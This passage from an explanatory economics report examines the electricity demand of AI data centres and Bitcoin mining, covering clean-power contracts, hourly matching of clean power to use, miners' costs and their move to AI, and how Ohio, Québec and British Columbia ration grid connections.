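Fervo reported in 2024 that drilling costs at its site in Utah had fallen from $9.4 million to $4.8 million per well. These are the company's own figures, and drilling is only part of the cost of a plant. Costs may stop falling once Fervo has used the best sites. Governments could also have paid for the early plants, as Germany did for solar power.

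The argument also applies to nuclear power and batteries. Google is working with Kairos Power on advanced reactors in Tennessee. The IEA reports that a data-centre operator has signed an agreement for the largest battery project ever by energy capacity, four times the previous record. The agency expects the project to help bring long-duration storage to market. It also found from share prices since the launch of ChatGPT that investors don't expect AI to lift the energy sector as a whole. Some nuclear companies and energy start-ups have become more closely linked to AI, but so have gas turbine makers. AI demand may therefore speed up both clean technology and gas power.

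### New wind and solar farms

Wind and solar contracts are much larger. In 2024 Microsoft and the investment firm Brookfield agreed to develop more than 10,500 megawatts of new renewable capacity in the United States and Europe between 2026 and 2030. Running at an average of 30 per cent of its maximum output, that capacity would generate about 28 terawatt-hours a year.

A new plant with a data-centre contract might have been built without it. As with Irish wind farms, this depends on whether the main obstacle was finance, which a contract can provide, or permits and grid connections, which it can't. The contract is also less likely to be the reason a solar plant was built when solar power is the cheapest source available, because a developer who loses Microsoft as a customer can often sell to a power company instead.

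A large buyer can still bring projects forward by several years or accept a risky location that other buyers avoid. Judging a particular contract requires knowing whether the developer had other offers, which companies rarely publish.

### Electricity's share of the cost of an AI data centre

Cheap clean power could still increase emissions if it led to much more computing. How much computing it can add depends on electricity's share of the total cost. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that an AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, of which Nvidia's products account for about $35 billion. The table uses the middle of that range and spreads each cost over an assumed lifetime.

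| Item | Cost per kilowatt | Lifetime | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips and related equipment | $35,000 | 5 years | $7,000 | 76% |
| Building, cooling, power equipment and other hardware | $20,000 | 15 years | $1,330 | 14% |
| Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | – | – | $880 | 10% |

This estimate is close to the earlier one of 9 per cent. It leaves out staff and interest costs, and including them would reduce electricity's share. If chips became obsolete after three years, the share would be about 6 per cent.

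If electricity makes up 10 per cent of the cost of computing, halving its price would increase computing by only about 8 per cent, as in the earlier example. Data-centre electricity use grew by 17 per cent in 2025 alone, so cheap power is at most a weak cause of the boom.

Delay costs far more, because leaving finished chips idle for a year for lack of power wastes $7,000 per kilowatt, as much as eight years of electricity costs. Companies can avoid some of this loss by installing the chips elsewhere or ordering them later, but they still lose a year of revenue from the site.

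Grid connections are valuable for the same reason. Constellation got permission to transfer 760 megawatts of connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia to Three Mile Island, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). Peterson Corio also says speed is a main advantage of upgrades, because they use sites that already have a connection. A clean-power contract that secures an earlier connection could increase AI's electricity use more than one that only lowers the price.

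### Whether companies pay more than the market price

Talen and Amazon have not published a price per megawatt-hour, but the contract's $18 billion total allows a rough estimate. If Amazon took the full 1,920 megawatts for 17 years, it would pay about $63 per megawatt-hour. Because deliveries build up until 2032, the average price is probably closer to $75.

When the companies signed, a comparable market price was about $45: $34 for energy (the 2024 average) and $11 for capacity (at the 2025/26 auction price). By that measure, Amazon agreed to pay $18 to $30 extra. The gap has since narrowed. The EIA's forecast increase of 41 per cent for 2026 would raise the energy price to at least $48, and capacity now adds about $14. The total of $62 is close to the lower estimate of the contract price. The contract runs to 2042, so part of any extra payment insures Amazon against later price increases.

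Microsoft probably pays much more than the market price for power from Three Mile Island. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated in 2024 that its price was $110 to $115 per megawatt-hour. Paying that instead of a market price of $45 would raise the full cost of an AI data centre by only about 6 per cent.

Paying extra is some evidence that a contract is additional, because a plant that can't survive at market prices needs a buyer who will pay more. But the extra money can also go to the owner of a profitable plant. Susquehanna's electricity costs less than $24 per megawatt-hour to produce, so at $63 to $75 Talen would earn a margin of at least $39 per megawatt-hour without building anything. Even a contract at the market price can make a new plant possible if a bank agrees to lend because of it.

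### Annual and hourly matching

When companies claim to run on clean power, they usually mean that they buy as much of it over a year as they use. A data centre that draws a constant 100 megawatts uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. If it pays for a new solar farm that generates 300 megawatts for eight hours a day and nothing at night, the farm also produces 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, so the annual match is 100 per cent. The hourly match is only 33 per cent, because the farm sends a surplus of 1,600 megawatt-hours to the grid around midday and the data centre takes the same amount from other plants at night.

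The effect on emissions depends on which plants respond:

| What the exported solar power replaces | What supplies the data centre at night | Net emissions per day |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | Gas | 0 tonnes |
| Other solar power, which goes to waste | Gas | +592 tonnes |
| Gas | Coal | +1,008 tonnes |
| Coal | Gas | −1,008 tonnes |

Annual matching works well on a grid that burns gas all day but badly on one that already has too much solar power at noon. To match its electricity use every hour, the data centre would need batteries or a plant that runs at night, such as a geothermal or nuclear one. This costs more, but it creates demand for the technologies that a mostly solar grid lacks.

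Xu, Ricks and colleagues at Princeton University used a model of the American grid to compare annual and hourly matching in *System-level impacts of voluntary carbon-free electricity procurement strategies* (2024). Annual matching had little effect on long-run emissions, largely because the cheap wind and solar farms that companies chose would have been built for other customers anyway. Hourly matching cut emissions more and encouraged earlier use of storage and clean plants with steady output, but it cost more. These results depend on the model's assumption that developers can build whatever is profitable. Annual matching could have a larger effect where a lack of finance holds projects back.

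The rules for reporting may change. Most large companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose 2015 guidance allows annual matching, often with distant plants in the same country. In October 2025 the organisation proposed to require hourly matching with plants that could plausibly deliver power to the buyer's grid region, with exemptions for smaller users. The consultation closed in January 2026, and the organisation planned to publish the final standard in 2027. Google supports hourly matching, while Amazon and Meta have favoured counting the emissions that a clean plant avoids, wherever it is.

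The draft would not require the clean plants to be new. A company could match every hour of its consumption with electricity from a reactor that has run since the 1980s, and report almost no emissions while gas plants replaced that electricity for other customers. Existing reactors are especially attractive under hourly rules because their output is steady, so the change could encourage more contracts like Amazon's for Susquehanna unless there is a separate test for whether the power is additional.

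## Speculative demand for cheap power: Bitcoin mining and unbuilt data centres

Electricity is about a tenth of the cost of an AI data centre, so technology companies can pay extra for power that is clean or available early. Electricity makes up most of Bitcoin miners' costs, so they look for the cheapest power. Bitcoin is a digital currency that no central bank issues. Miners run machines that compete to solve a mathematical puzzle. Whoever solves it first adds the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and receives new coins.

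### Why miners need the cheapest power

The network's rules set the reward at 3.125 bitcoins per block, and a block appears about every ten minutes. Miners therefore share about 450 new bitcoins a day, however many machines they run. Users' fees add less than 1 per cent. In simplified form, the formula in CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026) is:

daily revenue of a machine = its share of the network's computing power × bitcoins paid out per day × price of a bitcoin

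When miners add machines, blocks appear faster for a while. After every 2,016 blocks, the software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle to restore the average of one block every ten minutes. In the second half of November 2026, a block appeared every 9 minutes and 18 seconds on average. The difficulty then rose by 7.61 per cent, so each machine earned 7.08 per cent fewer bitcoins for the same electricity, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). Extra machines raise electricity use without a lasting increase in the supply of coins. Bitcoin's supporters reply that the extra machines make the record harder to falsify, because an attacker would need more than half of the network's computing power.

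Two machines from the same manufacturer show how little miners can pay for electricity. The figures come from Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*, and apply to 6 December 2026, when mining revenue was at a record low:

| | Newer machine (S21 XP) | Older machine (S19K Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use per day | 87.5 kWh | 66.2 kWh |
| Revenue per day | $5.14 | $2.28 |
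| Power bill at 5 cents per kWh | $4.37 | $3.31 |
| Left for all other costs | $0.77 | −$1.03 |
| Revenue per megawatt-hour | $59 | $34 |

At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the price assumed earlier for AI data centres, both machines would lose money every hour they ran.

Mining has a much larger rebound than AI. The total reward doesn't depend on what a computation costs, so miners can afford twice as many computations if the cost halves, which is a price elasticity of 1. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity takes 85 per cent of the newer machine's revenue. If it also makes up 85 per cent of miners' costs, the earlier formula gives a rebound of about 85 per cent for a small gain in efficiency. Halving the price of electricity would raise mining's electricity use by about 74 per cent, compared with 8 per cent in the AI example. The response is weaker when bitcoin is expensive and miners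 spend more on new equipment. If electricity made up half of all costs, halving its price would raise use by a third.

The Bitcoin network would use about 120 terawatt-hours a year if every machine were as efficient as the newer model, and about 210 if every machine were only as efficient as the older one. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025.

### Who paid for mining in upstate New York and China

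Upstate New York attracted miners early with its cold climate, cheap electricity and large hydropower plants. Benetton, Compiani and Morse (2023), in *When cryptomining comes to town*, estimate what this cost other customers. Comparing prices before and after the miners arrived would not have been enough, because weather and local demand also affect prices. The economists used the price of bitcoin instead. When it rises, miners use more electricity, but households and small shops have little reason to change how much they want. The estimate has three steps:

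1. Measure how much local electricity prices rise when bitcoin becomes more expensive.
2. Measure how far households and small businesses cut their use in response. The elasticities were only 0.07 and 0.17, so most customers simply paid more.
3. Calculate what prices would have been without mining, and add up the difference.

The average household paid an extra $88 a year and the average small business $168. The total was $204 million for households and $92 million for small businesses. Towns with mines collected almost $40 million more in local revenue, which offset about 14 per cent of the loss.

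Anything else that pushed up electricity prices while Bitcoin rose from about $600 in 2016 to $7,500 in 2018 could inflate these figures, though adjusting for the weather hardly changed them. Most of the $296 million is a transfer to power producers, not a loss to the economy as a whole, because customers used nearly the same amount of electricity at a higher price. Benetton et al. put the producers' extra revenue at no more than $415 million and assume that at least 15 per cent of it was profit. The share is probably much higher for existing hydropower plants, because their running costs don't rise with the market price.

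Chinese provinces set electricity prices, so miners could not drive them up, and when power ran short some users went without. Benetton and colleagues compared 52 inland cities where miners had arrived with other inland cities. After the miners came, annual investment in buildings and equipment fell by 19 per cent, wages by 10 per cent and local output by 8.2 per cent. These are very large effects for one industry. Miners may have chosen cities where struggling factories had already left power to spare, but the economists found no sign that the two groups of cities had followed different trends before the miners arrived.

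A similar conflict arose in Norway in 2023, this time over an ordinary data centre. The ammunition maker Nammo wanted to expand during the war in Ukraine, but TikTok's data centre had already taken the available power. The local power company said it served customers in the order they applied.

China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, and the American share of the world total grew from about 8 per cent in 2020 to more than 30 per cent. The network pays the same reward wherever the machines are, so a ban in one country raises the income of miners elsewhere.

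### Chelan County's hydropower

The public utility in Chelan County, Washington State, sells hydropower to meet about 200 megawatts of local demand. Four bitcoin mining companies asked it for 100 megawatts each, according to The Bond Buyer's *Power-hungry bitcoin miners offer risks and rewards for Washington utilities*. KPQ's *Chelan PUD Extends Crypto Moratorium* reports that the cryptocurrency operations the utility had authorised, together with similar businesses, used no more than 16 megawatts. In March 2018 the utility's commissioners voted unanimously to stop processing miners' applications.

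Chelan PUD had already tried to make large computing customers pay for their connections. Clearing Up's *Chelan PUD Closes In on New High-Density Load Rate* describes an earlier proposal that included an up-front charge of $190 per kilowatt. A 100-megawatt mine would have owed $19 million at that rate, although the proposed tiers only went up to an average of 5 megawatts. The utility later linked miners' electricity price to the wholesale market because it would have to buy power there to serve them, as one of its advisers explained in The Chain Bulletin's *Crypto Mining Faced with Higher Electrical Bills in Chelan County*.

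As with Amazon's contract for Susquehanna, selling an existing plant's output to a new customer means another plant has to generate more. The local rate covers the cost of running an old dam, but the market price is much closer to the cost of supplying a new customer.

By 2023 only seven connections, totalling 9 megawatts, fell under the new rate, according to KPQ's *Chelan PUD Delays Cryptocurrency Rate Hike Second Time In 2023* (2023). The utility had also proposed putting data centres in the same class, because their demand looked the same on its system. The moratorium had kept other miners out, so the 9 megawatts don't show how many would have paid the market price.

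### Whether miners use only surplus power

Miners say they buy power nobody else wants, such as wind power at night when demand is low, and switch off when the grid is short. They have a good financial reason to switch off. At early-December prices, a miner who pays the hourly market price loses money on the newer machine when power costs more than $59 per megawatt-hour, and on the older one above $34. Prices can be many times higher during a shortage. A miner with a fixed-price contract has the same incentive if it can resell its power, because reselling a megawatt-hour at a market price of, say, $1,000 brings in far more than mining with it.

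The switch-off price depends on the price of bitcoin as well as on the grid. At the end of October 2026, with bitcoin above $81,000, the newer machine earned about $107 per megawatt-hour. It would have kept running at power prices that were too high for it five weeks later.

The claim about surplus power is weaker. In the American example of dispatch, coal plants cost $25 per megawatt-hour to run and older gas plants $30. Even at December's low revenue, the newer machine makes money at both prices, so its owner will run it when coal or gas plants have to burn more fuel to supply it. Running only on surplus power is also a poor use of equipment. If free power were available for a tenth of the year, the newer machine would earn about $188 a year and take more than five years to pay for itself, even if it cost only $1,000.

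Texas, where many miners operate, has some of the cheapest industrial electricity in the country, at as little as $60 per megawatt-hour for large customers. That was slightly more than the newer machine earned per megawatt-hour in early December, so Texan miners who paid $60 around the clock would have done better to switch off. To stay in business, they would have needed a cheaper contract, payments for switching off, or hourly prices that let them avoid the expensive hours. This supports the miners' claim to be flexible, but it doesn't mean the power they use is surplus.

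### Why mining companies are turning to AI

The same electricity earns far more when it runs AI chips. The table converts rents into revenue per megawatt-hour, assuming that customers rent every chip all year:

| Use | Rent per chip per hour | Revenue per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Older Bitcoin machine | – | $34 |
| Newer Bitcoin machine | – | $59 |
| Nvidia GB300 chips at a deliberately low rent | $3 | $1,370 |
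| Nvidia H200 chips, SpaceX's asking price for early 2027 | $5 | $3,700 |
| Nvidia Blackwell chips in small clusters | $10–12 | $4,600–5,500 |

The low GB300 rent comes from SemiAnalysis, which equates $3 an hour per chip with about $12 billion a year per gigawatt. This implies about 2.2 kilowatts per chip, which is also the figure in the Blackwell row. For the H200, the table uses 1.36 kilowatts per chip, the average at the Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts of power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

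AI equipment costs much more than mining machines, but AI leaves more money per megawatt-hour even after that cost. The earlier estimate of $9,000 a year per kilowatt for AI equipment comes to about $1,030 per megawatt-hour. With electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour, the lowest AI rent in the table leaves about $290 after both costs, before staff and interest. The newer mining machine leaves $9 after electricity, before the cost of the machine.

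A mining company's most valuable asset may therefore be its grid connection, since a new data centre could wait years for one. ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports that Hut 8 had signed AI contracts worth $26.6 billion, and that Core Scientific and TeraWulf had made multi-billion-dollar deals. Jones (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Turn to AI as Difficulty Squeezes Profit*, also names higher electricity costs as a reason for miners' move to AI.

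Converting a mine to AI does not necessarily reduce the electricity that mining uses worldwide. When one company leaves, the remaining miners divide its share of the reward, which encourages them to add machines. The network's computing power fell to about 868 exahashes (billion billion guesses at the puzzle) per second in late July 2026, roughly 12 per cent below its peak. By late October it had recovered to nearly 1,100, even as companies moved sites to AI, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026). Changes in bitcoin's price probably also contributed to the fall and the recovery.

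The conversion also makes a site less flexible. A miner with the newer machine stops when electricity reaches $59 per megawatt-hour, but someone renting out AI chips at $3 an hour loses money by stopping unless electricity costs more than $1,370. The customer may also have a contract that guarantees access to the chips. After a 100-megawatt mine that used to switch off on the hottest afternoons is converted, the grid has to supply its 100 megawatts at those times too. Even if the site's annual consumption stays the same, the region may need more power plants.

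Not every Bitcoin mine is suitable for AI. Mining machines exchange very little data, so they can run in a shed beside a remote dam. Training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and customers pay more for clusters with fast links between the chips. In November 2026 SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that rents were falling for deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer while some tightly connected clusters were becoming more expensive (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). An AI site that answers users' requests also needs a good external network connection.

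### Why grid operators receive too many requests

Bitcoin miners and developers of AI data centres both speculate, miners on the price of bitcoin and developers on customers they don't yet have. Many of these developers apply for grid connections long before they are ready to build.

Applying for a connection has often cost little, while a delay can cost a developer a year or more of revenue. A developer that wants one 500-megawatt data centre but doesn't know which power company can connect it first has good reason to apply to several. If it applies to five, the companies' combined forecasts include 2,500 megawatts for a project that will use at most 500. Landowners without a customer can also apply, hoping to sell the site for more once it has a connection.

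None of these requests uses electricity, but they can still cost other customers money. If a power company builds lines for data centres that never open, its other customers have to pay for those lines. Expected demand can also raise prices before anyone has built anything, as in PJM's capacity auctions.

### What happened when Ohio asked for a commitment

AEP Ohio, the largest power company in the state, stopped accepting new data centres in 2023. It had enquiries from 50 customers for a total of 30,000 megawatts, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. Its existing customers together need 8,000 to 10,500 megawatts at peak times. In July 2025 the state regulator ordered a special tariff for data centres. It adopted a settlement backed by AEP Ohio, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart, and rejected a rival one from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others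 (PUCO, 2025).

The main terms apply to new data centres that need more than 25 megawatts:

- Developers must first pay a non-refundable fee for a study of their connection.
- Contracts last 12 years, including up to four years in which demand can build up.
- The largest customers pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. Vorys, a law firm, puts the previous minimum at 65 per cent.
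- Customers can leave five years after the build-up period if they pay a fee equal to 36 months of minimum charges, as Power Magazine reports.
- Companies without strong credit ratings must provide collateral equal to half of their minimum charges.

A customer that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 therefore pays network charges for 85. AEP Ohio originally proposed a minimum of 90 per cent, and 95 per cent for mobile data centres, such as some Bitcoin mines, which can leave most easily (Utility Dive).

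New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* gives the results up to February 2026:

| Stage | Demand |
|---|---|
| Enquiries before the tariff | Over 30,000 MW |
| Projects that asked for a study | 13,023 MW at 36 sites |
| Contracts signed under the tariff | 5,642 MW |
| Contracts signed before the tariff | 12,219 MW |

Only 19 per cent of the original enquiries led to contracts under the new terms. AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects, as intended. The remaining 81 per cent is an upper limit on the speculative share, because some developers may have had real customers and moved to a state with easier terms.

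Manufacturers, who pay for the same grid, doubt that the original 30,000 megawatts reflected real demand. Ryan Augsburger, president of their state association, told The Marietta Times (*AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, 2026) that AEP had never used the figure as a forecast for planning, and that the drop hadn't changed what the company was telling PJM about future demand. The association estimated that the later figure of about 13,000 megawatts was still at least 3,300 too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. It objects to treating minimum payments as guaranteed electricity use, because a company may well pay for 85 megawatts as insurance and use far less.

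The payments are also small compared with the cost of an AI data centre. Suppose the network charge is $10 per kilowatt a month. The minimum payment for 100 megawatts would be $850,000 a month, or about $82 million over the eight years after the build-up period. Building the data centre and filling it with computers would cost $4 billion to $5 billion. The tariff can deter a landowner with no customer, but a large company that is too optimistic about AI can easily afford the payments.

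Contracts have grown rapidly since then. Howland (2026) reports in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* that large customers' contracts with AEP Ohio's parent company reached 84 gigawatts across all its states in October 2026, up 22 per cent, mainly because of a single 10.4-gigawatt data centre in Ohio. With that project, AEP Ohio's contracts would total about 28,000 megawatts, close to the original 30,000 megawatts.

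Its developer, SB Energy, has agreed to pay $4.2 billion for new transmission lines to the site, where AEP Ohio expects power to begin flowing in 2029 (AEP (2026)). This is a much firmer commitment than an enquiry. If the finished campus ran constantly, it would use 91 terawatt-hours a year, over a third of what all American data centres used in 2025. At $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, it would cost more than $400 billion. But the lines are only about 1 per cent of that cost, so SB Energy could pay for them and still build much less than it has planned.

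### Falling chip rents and idle capacity

A finished data centre can also have too few customers, but there was little sign of this early in 2026. Companies were renewing leases on Nvidia's older H100 chips at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, and half of the providers contacted for SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* had sold out. That summer, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, still expected demand to exceed the company's capacity through 2027, according to Tunguz.

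In November, SpaceX, which rents out large numbers of AI chips, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips, and SpaceX offered them to other customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the current market price. 资本记事 (2026) reports both changes in *杰文斯悖论失灵，AI降温面临重估* and adds that some lenders now lend only 50 per cent of the value of AI equipment, down from 80. Shares in Iren, a mining company that has moved into AI, fell by 40 per cent in a month.

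Contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell by 10 per cent in November, the first monthly decline for most types of contract. SemiAnalysis attributes this to new supply rather than weaker demand, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Nvidia's partners are adding more than 600 megawatts, much of it for leases of one to three years. Because of American export rules, about 300 megawatts once rented by foreign customers needs new tenants. SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts in the expectation that customers will come.

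The supply explanation is plausible, since rents had been rising steeply until then. The price of Nvidia's B200 chips was still 48 per cent higher in late November than in late August. Anthropic may also have given up its H200s because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Musk said that SpaceX urgently wanted to rent more GB300s, though SpaceX also rents out chips and benefits if customers believe they are scarce. Lower rents show that small customers have more choice, but not how many chips are idle.

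Unlike a data centre that exists only as a grid request, idle chips use some electricity if their owner leaves them switched on. They also take up a grid connection that another customer could use. The 50,000 H200s, at 1.36 kilowatts each, need about 68 megawatts in full use. SpaceX can switch them off if nobody rents them, but it will already have paid for them.

Overbuilding is more likely to make computing cheap than to leave most chips idle for long. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a GB300 chip uses about 22 cents of electricity an hour. Its owner gains by renting it out for anything more than that plus a few other running costs, even if the rent never covers the purchase price. A new data centre needs about $2.50 an hour per chip to pay for its equipment, buildings and electricity, so rents of $10 to $12 an hour still give companies a strong reason to build. If rents fell below $2.50,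 construction would slow, but existing chips would keep running as long as people found uses for them. Many of those uses would be worth too little to justify building a data centre, but they would need just as much electricity.

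## Québec and British Columbia: deciding which uses get hydropower

Ohio's tariff tests whether a developer is serious, but not whether its computing is worth the electricity. Québec and British Columbia, two Canadian provinces that get most of their electricity from hydropower, also decide which kinds of customer get a connection, and both give AI priority over Bitcoin mining.

### How Québec approves large connections

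Hydro-Québec, the province's public power company, is Québec's main electricity distributor. As economy minister, Fréchette (2025) explained to the cabinet in *Projet de règlement d'application de l'article 76* that distributors normally have to supply anyone in their territory who asks. But new projects that need 5 megawatts or more, enough power for about 4,000 homes, require the minister's permission.

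The energy regulator's files include a description of the procedure, submitted by FCEI (2024), a small-business federation. Officials check whether the grid can supply the project, and Hydro-Québec estimates the cost and the wait. If the applicant is still interested, officials assess the project as a whole. Gouvernement du Québec's *Attribution responsable et durable de notre électricité* (2023) lists the criteria:

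- the grid's technical capacity and the project's effects on it
- benefits to the economy and to regional development
- environmental and social impact
- consistency with government policy

The price an applicant would be willing to pay is not on the list.

In the first round, the government accepted 11 of 21 projects, which accounted for 956 of the 2,671 megawatts requested, according to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Une première sélection de projets industriels de plus de 5 MW* (2023). The other ten had requested about twice as much power on average, so size may have counted against them. When the government later announced another 11 projects, it said it had refused 24, totalling 1,345 megawatts.

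A cabinet memorandum by the Gouvernement du Québec (2026) describes two weaknesses in the procedure. Officials have to assess hospitals, housing and electric public transport, which delays projects that hardly anyone opposes. The minister also has no control over a customer who gets a connection for one purpose and later uses it for another. This matters because cryptocurrency mining sites can be converted to AI. The mining company Bitfarms, now called Keel, converted 13 sites in North and South America to AI and similar computing, The Logic reports.

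### Higher prices for data centres and miners

In February 2026, Hydro-Québec asked the regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, for a new data-centre rate and a higher mining rate. It based the proposed data-centre rate mainly on the cost of new supply rather than the lower average cost of all its power (*Nouveau tarif CD applicable aux centres de données*, 2026). Decoder.ca's *Hydro-Québec Targets Data Centre Power Rates* (2026) gives the proposed mining rate.

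| | Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| What large data centres pay now (implied by the proposed increase of 91 per cent) | About 7 |
| Proposed data-centre rate | 13 |
| Cost of new supply, including capacity | 14 |
| Proposed mining rate | 19.5 |

The data-centre rate would roughly cover the cost of serving these customers. The mining rate is 5.5 cents above the cost of new supply, although a mine that runs day and night should cost no more to serve than a data centre. Hydro-Québec justifies the mining rate by citing mining's heavy energy use and more limited economic benefits for Québec, so the extra 5.5 cents reflects a judgement about the value of mining.

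The two rates would affect AI data centres and miners very differently. For an AI data centre, an extra 6 cents per kilowatt-hour comes to about $530 a year for each kilowatt and adds less than 6 per cent to the full cost estimated earlier. Noovo Info's *La hausse des tarifs d'électricité ne devrait pas dissuader les centres* (2026) also reports that the increase should not deter data centres. The mining rate equals about 14 American cents per kilowatt-hour. The newer mining machine described earlier earned less than 11 American cents per kilowatt-hour at the end of October 2026 and 6 in early December, so it would have lost money at both times.

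Price alone will not determine who gets connected. Québec's large data centres had a combined peak demand of only 187 megawatts in 2025. According to a report quoted in *Les centres de données veulent l'équivalent en électricité de 2 millions* (Niquet, 2026), Hydro-Québec revealed in October 2026 that the government was examining data-centre requests for 2,500 megawatts, more than 13 times that peak. Some of these requests may be speculative. Hydro-Québec expects data-centre demand to pass 1,000 megawatts by 2035.

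The proposal includes some protection against inflated requests by requiring data centres to commit to a ten-year schedule of growing demand and pay a penalty if their peak falls below 60 per cent of the scheduled level. A revised text from Hydro-Québec (2026) also lets a customer offer more than the standard rate in its application, subject to the regulator's approval. If officials gave weight to such offers, the procedure would become a little more like an auction.

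### The court ruling on Québec's rates

The government supported both rate increases with decrees. Under Québec law, it can tell the regulator its economic, social and environmental concerns, and the regulator must take them into account. In one decree, the government called for a mining rate at least as high as the deterrent rate for unauthorised mining, now about 18 cents. In the other, it said the data-centre rate should reflect the cost of new supply.

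Hive and Bitfarms (2026) asked the Superior Court to annul the mining decree, arguing that its purpose was to drive their industry out of Québec. By then both companies had largely left mining for AI. Énergie Flumen, a Québec company, brought a second case, and an association of large industrial power users supported the challenges.

On 26 October 2026 Justice Elif Oral annulled both decrees. According to *Jusqu’où Québec peut-il guider la Régie de l’énergie?* (Fleury, 2026), the court found that the government had dictated a result or the means of reaching it, instead of expressing concerns. The ruling limits the government's power over the regulator but does not prevent the regulator from charging miners more. Hydro-Québec is still seeking both increases (BNN Bloomberg, *Hydro-Québec to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling*, 2026), and the hearings were to continue in December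 (Régie de l’énergie, *Liste des pièces du projet R-4333-2026*, 2026).

The environmental group Équiterre wants a moratorium on data centres. According to CTV News' *Data centres* (2026), it is demanding a proper analysis before Québec offers its electricity to "American billionaires". Patriquin (2026) says in *Quebec shut the door on crypto* that the province has opened the door wide to AI.

### British Columbia's separate shares for AI and other data centres

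British Columbia suspended new connections for cryptocurrency mining in December 2022. The forestry company Conifex Timber, which had planned mining sites, challenged the suspension, and the province's Supreme Court dismissed its case in 2024.

According to Hydro-Québec's filing, British Columbia then reserved 300 megawatts for AI data centres and 100 for other data centres, starting in 2026. The province allocates each block by auction, and cryptocurrency miners cannot bid. If the AI data centres ran at the full 300 megawatts constantly, they would use about 2.6 terawatt-hours a year.

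Officials therefore decide how much electricity each kind of computing gets, while bidders compete within each block. The winning bids could show how much officials value one use over another. Suppose the lowest winning bid is 15 cents per kilowatt-hour for AI and 9 cents for other data centres. Moving a megawatt to the AI block would bring in another 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. If officials leave the blocks unchanged, they are in effect treating other data centres as worth at least 6 cents per kilowatt-hour more to the public than they bid.

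### Four measures of benefit

Calling a use "less beneficial" can mean at least four things.

**What buyers will pay** is the easiest measure to observe, and bidders who exaggerate it end up paying more. But a bid depends on the bidder's wealth and alternatives as well as on how useful the electricity is. A company won't pay 15 cents in Québec if it can get equally good power elsewhere for 10.

**Benefit to users beyond the price** is what people would have paid for a service minus what they did pay. If a student would pay $30 a month for a chatbot but gets it for free, the benefit is $30 a month, and bids for electricity don't include that benefit. Estimating the total requires knowing what people use AI for, which is one reason Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford want companies to disclose how their AI is used.

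**Local jobs and taxes** matter a lot to provincial politicians. But counting every job as a gain overstates the benefit, because many of the workers would have found other jobs. The gain is the difference between what workers earn and what they would have earned elsewhere, plus any reduction in unemployment.

**Harm to others** includes emissions, noise, water use and air pollution. Hydropower causes few emissions in Québec, but the province exports electricity to the north-eastern United States, where it can replace gas power. If new data centres reduced those exports by a constant 1,000 megawatts, and efficient gas plants supplied that power instead, emissions would rise by about 3.2 million tonnes a year.

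Cryptocurrency mining does badly on most of these measures. Miners' bids are low, and extra machines don't increase the supply of coins, though they do make the network more secure. AI is harder to judge because the same chips can be used for drug research or to generate advertisements, and an official approving a connection doesn't know how they will be used in five years.

### When the highest bidder is the wrong choice

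Suppose a province can supply either a data centre that generates videos or a factory that wants to replace its gas heating with heat pumps. The numbers are illustrative:

| Dollars per megawatt-hour | Data centre | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Highest bid | 110 | 40 |
| Benefit to customers beyond the price | 20 | 5 |
| Gain to local workers and public services | 2 | 5 |
| Harm caused (−) or avoided (+) | −5 | +120 |
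| Total | 127 | 170 |

The data centre wins an auction easily, but the factory is the better use. With each megawatt-hour of electricity, the factory's heat pumps supply about three megawatt-hours of heat and avoid 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is worth $120 if a tonne does $200 of damage. The factory's bid doesn't include that $120 because the factory pays nothing for its emissions.

If the factory had to pay $200 for each tonne, it could bid $160 and win the auction, and officials would not have to compare videos with heating. But some AI companies could still outbid it. At the lowest chip rent given earlier, an AI data centre has about $340 per megawatt-hour left after paying for its equipment, which must cover electricity, staff and interest.

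The data centre may also open elsewhere if the province turns it away. Suppose it moves to a grid where power from gas plants costs $60 per megawatt-hour and causes another $74 in climate damage. Its customers get their videos either way, so hosting it in the province saves only those two costs, or $134 per megawatt-hour. The factory is still the better choice, but that would change if the other grid used coal instead of gas.

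### When officials choose worse than the market

A government may do worse than an auction if it gives too much weight to jobs. Suppose Québec has 100 megawatts to allocate. A factory promises 500 jobs and would pay 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the rate data centres pay now. A data centre promises 30 jobs and would pay 13 cents. Either would use about 830 gigawatt-hours a year, and supplying that power costs 14 cents per kilowatt-hour.

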